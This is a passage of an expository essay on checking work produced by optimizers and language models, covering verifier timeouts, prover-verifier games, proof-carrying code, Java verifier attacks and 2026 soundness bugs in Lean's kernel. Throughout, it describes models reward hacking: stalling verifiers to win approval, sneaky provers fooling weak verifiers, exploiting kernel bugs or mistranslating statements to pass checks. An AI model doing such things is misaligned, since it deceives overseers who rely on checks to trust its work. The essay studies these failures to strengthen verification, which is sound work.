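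This is an inference from how people work, and the experiments on formulas don't test it directly. Hemaspaandra and Williams make a similar suggestion, that small backdoors may arise from the structured ways people design complex systems, and that a full explanation might need assumptions from social science. The inference is also more about whether work is easy to check than whether it is correct. Bentley had a reason to believe his binary search was correct, but it held only for integers with no upper limit.

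If checking is easy because authors have reasons for what they write, it may not stay easy when an optimizer produces the work. A model rewarded for approval can produce a program that nobody has an argument for, and random changes that happen to pass the tests have no reason behind them. The view therefore also depends on optimizers ending up with work that has a short argument for its correctness.

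### Hard problems that nobody meets

Cryptography shows that hard problems are easy to produce on purpose. In the blog post *Rethinking Heuristica* (Computational Complexity, 2024), the theorist Lance Fortnow observes that advances in optimization and machine learning have made it possible to solve the NP problems that come up in practice, "and yet cryptography remains unscathed". Breaking a cipher is also an NP problem, so the hard problems must be concentrated among those that seldom come up in practical work. Researchers on SAT solvers suggested to Fortnow that the hard problems are the ones people design to be hard. He doesn't know how to express this mathematically. He notes that it doesn't match Heuristica, Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which NP problems are easy on average, because cryptography could not exist in such a world.

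A reader's comment below the post offers a social explanation. Small formulas that defeat every solver are easy to write, but solver developers ignore them because they don't occur in industry, and engineers avoid such patterns when they translate a problem into a formula. Developers and engineers both want the solver to finish, whereas in cryptography one side wants it to fail. Another reader objects that solvers often fail in practice too, and that people rarely publish the failures. The 148 exponential problems in the hardware data support that objection, since they came from a benchmark suite and not from a cipher.

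Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a stronger possibility, that hard instances may be "so difficult to generate that they are never encountered". In that case, for every efficient procedure that generates SAT instances, some efficient algorithm would solve most of what it generates. SAT could then be hard in the worst case but easy in practice.

Even if this were true, it would help a fixed verifier less than it seems to. The statement lets the algorithm depend on the generator, so someone can choose the solver after seeing where the instances come from. A fixed verifier's solver is chosen first, and the submitter can then adapt to it.

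The possibility is also incompatible with secure encryption. All cryptography requires *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse on random inputs. If they exist, some NP problem is hard on instances that an efficient procedure generates. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that a standard translation then produces hard instances of SAT as well, though with a very unnatural distribution. What survives is a weaker claim: people who aren't trying to produce hard instances seldom produce them. (The section "Can a submitter find inputs that a fixed verifier cannot settle?" considers submitters who do try.)

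### Why an optimizer might stay with easy work

There are two reasons to expect that a submitter under optimization pressure would still produce work that is easy to check. The first is that a language model learns from human writing before anyone trains it against a verifier, and developers can penalize it for moving away from that starting point. Suppose its outputs land in a weak spot with probability $w$ before this training and $w'$ after it. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, measured in bits, must be at least

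$$w'\log_2\frac{w'}{w} + (1-w')\log_2\frac{1-w'}{1-w}$$

If $w$ is one in a million, half of the outputs can land in the weak spot only if the divergence is at least 9 bits. With a divergence of 1 bit, at most 7% can land there. A strict enough penalty on divergence therefore keeps a model out of regions it almost never visited before.

However, this divergence adds up over the whole response. If a response has 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and the model's predictions shift by 0.02 bits per token on average, the total is 10 bits. The text could look much like the original at every point and still end up in the weak spot most of the time. The bound also doesn't help if $w$ wasn't already small, as with wrong patches that pass a weak test suite.

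The second reason is the gate rule. Suppose a submitter can choose between an honest attempt and a deliberately slow artifact, such as a worthless program wrapped in a computation that always exhausts the verifier's time limit. The verifier accepts an honest attempt with probability 0.3 and rejects it otherwise. The chances of getting through the gate are then:

| What the gate does with an unknown | Honest attempt | Deliberately slow artifact |
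|---|---|---|
| Passes it | 0.3 | 1 |
| Refuses it | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sends it to a further check that approves one slow artifact in 20 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

If the gate approves unknown results, stalling the verifier more than triples the chance of approval, and training on approval would teach a model to stall. If the gate rejects them, each slow artifact wastes an attempt. If the gate sends them to a further check, whether stalling helps depends on how hard the task is. When honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, a slow artifact is five times as likely as an honest attempt to get through, so the further check has to be stricter for harder tasks.

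A gate that rejects unknowns also favors correct work that is easy to check. Suppose a model writes correct solutions in two styles equally often, and the verifier settles 90% of the first style and 20% of the second within the time limit. If the model resubmits until approval, 82% of the approved solutions will be in the first style ($0.9/1.1$), and training on them will make that style more common still. This doesn't require the model to have any information about why the first style is easier to check. Optimization could in this way lead models to write the short arguments that human authors write out of habit.

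### Training for easy checking

Researchers have also made ease of checking an explicit goal of training. In an early example, *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to make it easier for verifiers to prove that no small change to an image alters the classification. Many neural networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If small changes to the image can flip the sign of a unit's input, the verifier may have to consider two cases for that unit, and up to $2^u$ combinations for $u$ such units. Training the networks to have fewer nonzero weights by itself made some infeasible checks feasible, and adding a penalty for units that could flip made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster. This worked because the researchers knew what made checking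 slow and could measure it during training. The failed explanations for SAT solvers suggest that such a measure is harder to find for programs in general.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a learned verifier to measure ease of checking. They trained OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems with known answers. As a baseline, they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, with a small penalty for diverging from its starting point. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on. The starting model had learned partly from human-written derivations, so the baseline is evidence against relying on a model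 to stay close to human work, though a larger penalty might have kept it closer.

The game adds a smaller model as verifier and gives the larger model, the *prover*, two roles. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, then train the prover against it.

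Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, they found its solutions as easy to judge as the starting model's, but the prover was less accurate than the baseline. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax* and acknowledge that stopping the baseline earlier or having a second model rewrite the solutions might reduce it.

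The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards and counted the steps each needed to find an exploit. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none found one within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round. Even smaller verifiers made training unstable, and verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds.

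In a variant of the experiment closer to the fixed-verifier case, the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for convincing the current verifier, whether or not its answers were correct. In the early rounds, its accuracy eventually fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally delayed this collapse, and some medium-sized verifiers came to withstand the full 8,000 steps. Rewarding the prover only for approval was thus enough to produce convincing wrong answers, and the improvement came from changing the verifier and having correct answers to train it on.

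Developers have since widely adopted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a correct result and usually ignores how easily a person could check the reasoning. This is closer to Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only baseline than to their prover-verifier game. They tested only one fairly easy dataset, and some of their human studies, including the one on sneaky solutions, were pilots with flaws they acknowledge. Their results show that training can produce legible solutions when it rewards legibility, at least for problems of this kind.

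### Where refusing unknowns falls short

No gate rule stops a false accept, and preferring work that is easy to check can even make one more likely. For example, the verifier with unbounded integers immediately accepts the faulty midpoint.

Refusal also excludes correct work that is hard to check. For a circuit with exponential growth, a longer limit allows only a few more steps. The excluded work may also be better than the work that is accepted. Hemaspaandra and Williams note that the structure that makes systems easy to verify can be a sign of inefficiency. They add that theory would predict that people are missing many more efficient and more secure designs. An optimizer that searches for fast code or compact circuits might find such designs, but the gate would reject them.

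These refusals create pressure to relax the rule. Suppose a company checks 1,000 changes a week, the verifier times out on 100 of them, and later review finds flaws in 2 of the 100. Refusing all 100 holds up 98 good changes to stop 2 bad ones. A manager sees the delays every week but not the failures prevented, and could reasonably decide to let timeouts through. But the 2% figure comes from submitters who gained nothing by causing timeouts. Once timeouts pass, any artifact slow enough to cause one is approved, and a model trained on those approvals can learn to produce them in large numbers. The company could instead raise the time limit or add a second check. Either would release some of the good changes without treating a timeout as an accept, but the extra checking would increase with the number of timeouts.

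## The view that the submitter should supply a proof

The company with 100 timeouts a week could also send each unsettled change back to its author and ask for a proof that the change is correct. Some computer scientists would require this for all work from untrusted sources. The verifier would refuse every artifact without a *certificate*, which is evidence that lets a simple checker confirm a claim quickly. Finding the evidence may take the submitter weeks, but the checker only has to go through it step by step.

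If the submitter must supply a proof, a verifier's success rate on human-written work no longer affects safety. CPAchecker settled 56% of SV-COMP's error-reachability tasks, and its rate on an optimizer's programs could be much lower. Under this rule, a lower rate means only that less of the optimizer's work gets approved. No flawed work gets through as long as the checker is sound and the proof establishes the right claim. Most of the disagreement about certificates concerns those two conditions.

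### Proof-carrying code

An operating system sometimes has to run an untrusted program inside its protected core, where one stray write to memory can crash the machine. Checking the program at every step slows it down. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the program comes with a formal proof that it is safe.

The operating system's designer publishes a safety policy that states what each machine instruction may do, which logical rules a proof may use, and what holds when the program starts. A mechanical procedure uses the program and the policy to compute a formula that, if true, guarantees that the program never breaks the policy. The submitter proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program. The operating system recomputes the formula from the program it received, and runs the program only if the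 attachment is a valid proof of that formula.

One of their examples is a table entry made of two memory words, a tag and a data word. A program may read both, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Let $r_0$ be the address of the entry, and let $rd(a)$ and $wr(a)$ mean that it is safe to read or write address $a$. Leaving out a technical condition on the size of $r_0$, the starting condition is

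$$rd(r_0) \;\wedge\; rd(r_0+8) \;\wedge\; (tag \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_0+8))$$

Suppose a program loads the tag, skips the next instruction if the tag is zero, stores a number in the data word, and returns. The procedure works backward from the end. Returning requires nothing, and the store requires $wr(r_0+8)$. The conditional skip limits that requirement to the case where the tag is not zero, and the load adds $rd(r_0)$. The result is

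$$rd(r_0) \;\wedge\; (tag \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_0+8))$$

Both parts already appear in the starting condition, so the proof takes only a few steps. If the submitter removes the conditional skip, the formula becomes $rd(r_0) \wedge wr(r_0+8)$. This doesn't follow from the starting condition, so no valid proof exists and the operating system rejects the program.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network traffic an application receives. They wrote the filters in hand-tuned assembly language and generated all the proofs automatically. Each proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those built with three established safe methods. None of the filters contained a loop. For a loop, the submitter must also supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*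 gives the example of an assembly program that adds up the numbers in a list. The invariant is only that one register holds a list and another holds an integer.

The operating system doesn't need to know who wrote the program. If someone alters the code or the proof, the check fails unless the altered program is also safe. Necula concludes that the recipient needs to trust only the checking program and the safety policy. This makes the approach attractive for work from an optimizer, whose methods may be obscure and incentives bad.

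Necula and Lee acknowledged that generating proofs is similar to verifying programs in general, which nobody can automate completely, and they considered this one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

### How Java's verifier came to check annotations

Java adopted a limited form of the idea. Java programs are distributed as *bytecode*, instructions for a virtual machine. Before running bytecode from an untrusted source, the virtual machine checks that the code follows Java's type rules, for instance that it never uses an integer as a reference to an object. In a survey of the subject, Leroy describes this check as crucial to Java's security, because a bug that lets badly typed code through can make an attack possible.

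The original verifier inferred the types. It stepped through each method with types in place of values, and merged the types wherever two paths through the code met. If a merge contradicted an earlier assumption, the verifier went through the method again, repeating until nothing changed. Ordinary programs needed only a few passes, and Java's users assumed that checking time was roughly proportional to program size.

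Gal, Probst and Franz (2003), in *A Denial of Service Attack on the Java Bytecode Verifier*, showed that verification time could grow with the square of a method's size. They wrote correct methods in which type information had to travel against the verifier's reading order, so each pass settled only a little more of the code. The largest had 7,280 blocks of five instructions and needed at least 7,280 passes, or about 265 million instruction visits. The slowest method took about 40 seconds to verify on a desktop computer of the time. Twenty such methods would have taken about 15 minutes, and a file of less than 3 kilobytes was enough to cause delays of minutes to hours.

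These programs were harmless and would eventually have passed. Gal and colleagues considered a cut-off but found it arbitrary, because it would also refuse some legitimate programs, such as those with the very long methods that some Java code generators already produced. In *Average Case vs. Worst Case*, Probst, Gal and Franz extended the point to compilers, data structures and processors. They argued that designers take too great a risk when they tune a system to typical inputs and hope that the worst case will be rare.

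The alternative was to supply the types with the code. The K Virtual Machine, a version of Java for small devices, already required *stack maps*, which list the types of the variables at each point where a jump can land. The verifier goes through the code once, starting from the listed types, and checks that every path arrives with types that match. It doesn't have to trust the list, because it rejects the code if, for example, the list gives a variable as an integer and one path arrives with an object reference. For the method with 7,280 blocks, a single pass means 36,400 visits. Gal and colleagues described stack maps as a very specific case of proof-carrying code.

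They were unsure whether the main version of Java would adopt the method, since older programs carried no annotations. Java 6 did adopt it, and the attack in Bodden's *A denial-of-service attack on the Java bytecode verifier* (2008) targets what he calls the "pre-Java6" verifier. But Java kept the inferring verifier for files in older formats. Requiring a certificate removes the slow cases only if the verifier rejects everything without one, and Java's designers weren't willing to reject every program that people had already compiled.

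Types were a favorable case for this approach, and few other properties of programs are as convenient. The compiler already has the types, so producing the certificate takes almost no work, and checking it never takes more than one pass.

### Language models as a source of proofs

*Proof assistants* apply the same division of labour to arbitrary mathematical claims. In Lean, the claim that the midpoint of a binary search lies between its two positions looks like this:

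```
theorem mid_ok (lo hi : Int) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ (lo + hi) / 2 ∧ (lo + hi) / 2 ≤ hi := by omega
```

The part before `:=` is the statement. The part after it calls `omega`, a procedure that searches for proofs in linear arithmetic. Lean translates the result into a fully explicit proof, and a comparatively small program called the *kernel* checks each step. If a bug in `omega` produced an invalid proof, the kernel would reject it. The search can therefore use any method, including a language model.

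Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, rely on this property. They translated cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, wrote down what it should do, and assigned some of the proofs to two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph. They write, "Every proof is checked by the Lean kernel, so AI output cannot compromise soundness." They call the kernel the trust boundary of their system.

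Their results also indicate which proofs were still hard to obtain in May 2026. The AI systems reliably handled lemmas about control flow, simple arithmetic and routine simplification. People still had to choose the specifications, find the loop invariants and work out the harder algebraic identities. The sample was small, consisting of two theorems that Aleph proved in February and informal trials on neighbouring lemmas.

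Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that on September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and fully formalized it in Lean. Proofs of this size are too long for people to read, so confidence in them depends almost entirely on the checker. Lean also suits RLVR, because the kernel's result can serve directly as the reward.

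The kernel can still be slow. A short proof can take a lot of work to check because the kernel sometimes has to evaluate a computation as part of it. Until August 2026, the depth at which the kernel stopped depended on the computer's memory layout, so the same proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The limit is now a fixed setting. Users can avoid slow evaluation by letting compiled code do the computation, but then they have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

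### The kernels' record in 2026

A false accept is worse in a proof checker than in a test suite. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who can get one contradiction past the checker can "prove" anything, from an easy exercise to an open conjecture. This is the most extreme form of the shared trick from the analysis of RLVR, since one discovery solves every task.

Years of honest use are weak evidence that no such exploit exists. Soundness bugs tend to occur in cases where the developers never considered the error, and people trying to write valid proofs have little reason to test those cases. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs.

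Language models have made such bugs much easier to find. In 2026, people working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven kernel bugs in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Several discoveries in Lean followed over the summer.

A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, code that runs while Lean processes the file and can change how Lean works. Mathematicians use them for notation and automation, but a dishonest submitter could use them to tamper with the checking. For proofs from people or systems that might cheat, the Lean developers recommend a tool called Comparator. It runs the submitted file in a sandbox, extracts the finished proof as plain data, and compares it with a trusted file that contains the statement.

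On July 22, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 announced a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram running there already had more direct ways to cheat, and the bug didn't affect Comparator.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's Lean proof had no gaps and passed the kernel, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the Lean developers, explains that the kernel skipped a check on one family of data-type definitions.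 Lean's ordinary input system catches such definitions, but a metaprogram can pass them directly to the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small example and reported the bug, and the developers posted a fix within an hour. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, released the same day, warn that the exploit worked even through Comparator.

The "disproof" also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel skipped, but the version used had a separate bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The proof was built so that the buggy version accepted the part the official kernel never inspected. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied the relevant part of that kernel's design.

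Checking with a second kernel remained useful, according to the postmortem, because the proof needed two different bugs to get through. Users who rely on this defence need current versions of both programs. Kumar believes the overlap in timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. The episode is also a warning about multiplying error rates. If two checkers each fail on one proof in a million, an honest proof will almost never defeat both, but a submitter who looks for a proof that defeats both is sampling from a different distribution. (The section "Can repairing the verifier keep pace?" considers independent checkers as a general defence.)

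The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, list twelve kernel changes. Five fixed known soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of those five bugs affected people who used Comparator without an external checker such as nanoda. Most of the rest made the kernel stricter without fixing a known soundness bug.

On September 9, Trail of Bits published a short false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. The security company found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. On some inputs, the compiled code for a text-handling function gave a different result from the function's logical definition, and the proof combined the two results into a contradiction. The fault was outside Lean's kernel. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions would have included an extra one, which records that the proof relies on compiled code.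 The Lean developers fixed part of the problem in about three hours and the rest in five days.

Klaus and colleagues' claim that AI output can't compromise soundness therefore holds only if the kernel is free of exploitable bugs, the checking happens outside the submitter's control, and someone inspects the assumptions. Each condition failed in at least one of the summer's cases. The cases show that exploitable kernel bugs existed and that people using language models could find them. They don't show that a model trained against Lean would find them by itself, because the Collatz "disproof" was partly a publicity exercise by someone with expert knowledge. The fixes came quickly, but only after somebody reported the bugs, and a model that exploited one during training would have no reason to report it.

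### A wager on whether experts would notice

Two people who work with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving systems correct, have bet $256 on a related question. One is an engineer with a background in security, and the other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity. The engineer wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets all of these conditions:

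- It claims a significant result and passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- They need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, either because the statement is subtly wrong or because the proof exploits a bug in Lean.

The Collatz "disproof" wouldn't have qualified, because people who reviewed it could tell that it was cheating.

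The engineer expects AI companies to train models heavily on theorem proving because it provides a clear reward, and points out that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Models may already have cheated in Lean. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to the Lean developers, and it isn't clear whether all of them came from a deliberate search or some came from models gaming their training. The engineer also argues that experience in security gives no reason to assume that any system is free of holes, and that people are bad at reading code designed to mislead them.

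The metaprogrammer accepts much of this and expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but disagrees about detection. Lean lets an expert examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel usually looks odd in at least one of them. For example, if someone writes out the flawed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Tampering also requires distinctive commands that a text search can often find. Since Comparator extracts the proof as plain data, experts can examine it without running any of the submitter's code.

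The metaprogrammer worries most about length. A small exploit is easy to find in a short proof, but a language model can produce 100 million lines. A reviewer would have to read 75 lines a second to finish even the 13 million lines of the Fermat formalization in 48 hours. Experts would have to rely on automated searches, which work best for tricks that people have anticipated. The metaprogrammer also admits to having thought less about subtly wrong statements.

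The terms of the bet leave out two important cases. A flawed proof doesn't count if nobody discovers the flaw, so the metaprogrammer could win despite undetected errors. And in training, nobody discusses a proof for 48 hours before the model receives its reward, so a model could be rewarded for thousands of proofs that any expert would immediately recognize as false.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

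Even a perfect kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement. The theorem `mid_ok` has a valid proof but misses the midpoint's overflow, because `Int` in Lean means the unbounded integers. A reader has to notice the `Int` to catch this. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* says the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee is that the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind.

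Klaus and colleagues provide a less obvious example. One of Aleph's two theorems concerns a function that decides how far a cryptographic protocol may shrink a problem in one round. In English, the claim is that the function never goes past the final size, but the formal version they print covers only calls in which no further input is waiting. The code appears to respect the limit when input is waiting too, since it takes the smaller of two distances, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

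The statement may also describe something other than the program that runs. Klaus and colleagues prove facts about a Lean translation of the Rust code. They cite an independent analysis that found that the output of one of their translation tools behaved differently from the original Rust, and they restricted their work to a class of functions for which the translation is reliable. Similar gaps appeared in lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The Hacker News discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an explanation of two bugs found later. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, because nobody had written a specification to exclude it. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

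Proofs are still a large improvement over tests, because a program that satisfies a specification on every input has far less room for error than one that passes a few dozen tests. But requiring a proof can also favor flawed programs when the specification is loose. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The proof is trivial, since an empty list is always in order. Proving a real sorting algorithm correct takes an argument about every step, so a model rewarded for accepted proofs would probably find the empty-list program first.

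The problem is worse if the submitter also writes the statement. A model that has to translate a conjecture into Lean and then prove it can make the proof easier by mistranslating it, for example by assuming contradictory conditions, from which anything follows. Lean users have already complained about AI-written "proofs" of famous problems that merely stated a trivial definition. Comparator helps only if someone trustworthy wrote the statement it compares against.

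How much people still have to read depends on the subject. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and involves only whole numbers, so anyone with some training can check the statement, however long the proof is. A theorem about fluid flow depends on definitions of derivatives, smoothness and energy, and a mistake in any of them can make the result meaningless. In proof-carrying code, one short safety policy covers every program, so the designer can examine it carefully. A full specification of what a large program should do may be nearly as long and as error-prone as the program itself.

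### Correct work without a short proof

A certificate rule also rejects some correct work. If NP and coNP differ, some flawless artifacts have no short proof, so making the submitter search for one doesn't help.

The length of the shortest proof for a particular artifact depends on the proof system. Resolution, the form of reasoning behind CDCL solvers, needs proofs exponentially long in $n$ to show that $n+1$ pigeons don't fit into $n$ holes, while Lean can prove this for all $n$ with a few lines of induction. A stronger system can therefore make proofs of some correct work short enough to be practical, but it also needs a larger checker with more places for bugs.

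Some correct programs can't be proved correct in a given system. For example, a program could go through every possible Lean proof in order of length and crash if it finds a contradiction. If Lean's logic is consistent, the program never crashes. But a Lean proof that it never crashes would also prove that Lean's logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

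Software companies rarely need programs like that one, though proofs can be impractical for more ordinary reasons. A human author's reason for trusting a program can be turned into a proof, but if an optimizer's code works only through many unrelated coincidences, the shortest proof might be little better than a list of all the cases. Even when a short proof exists, it can be hard to find. The AI provers in Klaus and colleagues' project failed to find some loop invariants even for functions of modest size.

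The submitter can sometimes change the program instead. Necula and Lee suggested inserting checks that run with the program. If a submitter can't prove that a calculated address is always one the program may read, the program can test each address before using it, which makes the proof easy. The tests slow the program somewhat. They also guarantee less than a proof of the original program would, because a program that stops when a test fails obeys the safety policy but doesn't finish its task.

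## Can a submitter find inputs that a fixed verifier cannot settle?

When a rule demands proofs, the submitter has to search for the argument, but most verifiers, including the tools in SV-COMP, still do that search themselves. The inputs they cannot settle matter only if a submitter can find them. Anyone can make a verifier run out of time or memory with an enormous file. Whether someone can find an artifact of moderate size that a verifier with a good record cannot settle is less obvious.

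### A generator for every solver

Results about formulas also apply to programs. Given any formula, a submitter can write a program that reads one bit per variable, evaluates the formula and crashes if the result is true. The program has a flaw exactly when the formula has a solution, so if a SAT solver cannot settle the formula, a verifier built on that solver usually cannot settle the program.

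Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, proved that if NP is not contained in BPP, then for every fast randomized SAT algorithm there is a fast randomized program that generates formulas the algorithm often gets wrong. "Fast" means that the running time on an input of length $n$ is at most $n^a$ for some fixed $a$. BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that some fast randomized algorithm answers correctly at least two times in three on every input. Most theorists believe that NP is not contained in BPP.

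The proof uses the algorithm's own answers to locate its mistakes. Let $B$ be the algorithm, and suppose for simplicity that it uses no randomness. It takes a formula and returns yes or no to whether the formula has a solution. Gutfreund and colleagues build a search procedure $S$ that uses $B$ to look for a solution. When $B$ returns yes on a formula, $S$ runs $B$ on the formula with the first variable set to false, then with it set to true. It keeps a version for which $B$ returns yes and fixes the next variable in the same way. Once every variable has a value, $S$ can check directly whether the values make the formula true.

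After the initial yes, $B$ can go wrong in two ways. It may answer yes to a formula and no to both versions of it. One of those three answers must be wrong, because a formula has a solution exactly when at least one of its two versions does. Or $B$ may answer yes all the way down to a set of values that makes the formula false, and then its last answer is wrong. Either way, $S$ is left with at most three formulas, and $B$ gets at least one of them wrong. $S$ reports a solution only after checking it.

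The next step is to write down the claim that $S$ fails at length $n$:

$$\varphi_n:\quad \text{there is a formula } x \text{ of length } n \text{ that has a solution, and } S \text{ does not find one}$$

This claim has short evidence, namely $x$ together with its solution. A checker can confirm the solution, run $S$ on $x$ and observe the failure. The claim is therefore in NP, and a standard translation turns it into a formula, much as the question about the midpoint became one. The generator runs $S$ on that formula. If the claim is true, the formula has a solution, and one of three things happens:

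- *$B$ answers no.* That answer is wrong, so $\varphi_n$ itself is a formula that defeats $B$.
- *$S$ gets stuck.* The formulas it is left with include one that $B$ gets wrong.
- *$S$ finds a solution.* The solution contains a particular formula $x$ on which $S$ fails. The generator then runs $S$ on $x$. Either $B$ wrongly answers no to $x$, or $S$ gets stuck and leaves at most three formulas that include a mistake.

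The argument needs $S$ because $B$ might err only on formulas without solutions, as an algorithm that always answers yes does. There would then be no obvious short evidence that $B$ errs at length $n$.

Many real verifiers already resemble $S$, since they back a reject with a failing input. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, states this version for solvers that either produce a solution or answer "don't know". If P and NP differ, then for any fast deterministic solver of this kind, a fast procedure outputs one formula at each length, and for infinitely many lengths that formula has a solution the solver misses. Turned into a program, a missed formula is a flawed artifact with an unknown verdict, and the gate rule determines whether it is accepted.

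For yes-or-no algorithms, the generator can't identify which of its candidate formulas the algorithm gets wrong, so it picks one at random. Gutfreund and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least 1/6 for algorithms without randomness and 3/100 for randomized ones. Vereshchagin explains that the 3/100 figure is low partly because they require every formula to have an exact length. If the length can vary, their method gives almost 1/6.

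Vereshchagin then doubles the error rate from 1/6 to almost 1/3. The rate was 1/6 because a randomized algorithm may give its more frequent answer only slightly more than half the time. Even on the formula where that answer is wrong, which is picked a third of the time, a single run may err only about half the time. His generator runs the algorithm many times on each of the three formulas. If the answers to one formula split more evenly than two to one, the generator outputs that formula, because the algorithm will be wrong on it at least about a third of the time whichever answer is correct. Otherwise it picks among the three with unequal probabilities, chosen so that the expected error is at least 1/3 whichever formula the algorithm gets wrong. Vereshchagin left open whether a generator can force an error rate of 1/2, the rate of random guessing. A submitter can submit all three formulas,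 so the exact fraction matters little in that case.

### The generator outspends the solver

In this theorem, someone fixes the algorithm first, then builds the generator with a copy of the algorithm's code inside it. A submitter who can read a fixed verifier's code is in the same position. The theorem is weaker than what cryptography needs, because a cipher has to resist algorithms that nobody has written yet.

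The generator also needs more time than the algorithm it defeats. The formula for $\varphi_n$ describes a run of $S$ on an input of length $n$, which can take at least $n^a$ steps, so the formula is at least about that long. Running $B$ on an input that long can take $(n^a)^a = n^{a^2}$ steps. For example, if $B$ takes $n^2$ steps, it needs a million steps on a formula of length $n = 1{,}000$, and the generator needs at least a trillion. Gutfreund and colleagues state the bound as $n^{d a^2}$ for some constant $d$. A different solver with that much time might handle everything this generator produces.

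The theorem guarantees mistakes only at infinitely many lengths, so there may be none at the length a particular submitter cares about. Vereshchagin proves a result for every $n$, but only under the stronger assumption that each solver fails somewhere in every range of lengths from $n$ to $n^c$, for some fixed $c$.

This construction is impractical against a real tool, because a 15-minute run at a billion steps a second takes about a trillion steps, and a formula describing it would be too long for the tool to read within its limit. The theorem is more useful for what it implies about Super-Heuristica, an imaginary world described by Gutfreund and colleagues in which one heuristic for an NP-complete problem does well on inputs from every efficient source. In such a world, a good enough verifier could handle whatever human programmers wrote or optimizers learned to produce. The theorem implies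 that no such heuristic exists unless NP is also easy in the worst case.

They also construct a single source that troubles every fast algorithm, including future ones. It picks a program at random from a short list, runs it, and outputs the result as a formula. The list grows slowly with $n$, so it eventually includes the generator that defeats any given algorithm. This source takes slightly more than polynomial time, and the error rate it guarantees shrinks toward zero as the list grows, though the shrinking can be as slow as one likes. (The section "Can repairing the verifier keep pace?" considers what the theorem means for a verifier that its developers patch.)

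### Professor Grouse and the young Gauss

How much more time a submitter needs depends on unsolved questions in complexity theory. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes the possible answers with a story about Professor Grouse, the teacher who told the young Carl Friedrich Gauss's class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. After Gauss embarrasses him, Grouse becomes obsessed with inventing a problem that Gauss can't solve. He has to be able to show the class a solution afterwards, so he is limited to problems whose solutions are easy to check. Here, Grouse is the submitter and Gauss is the verifier.

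| World | Can Grouse pose a problem that defeats Gauss? | Can he show the class the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica: NP problems are easy | No | Yes, but so can Gauss |
| Heuristica: hard cases exist but are hard to find | Only after working much longer than Gauss | Possibly, after that work |
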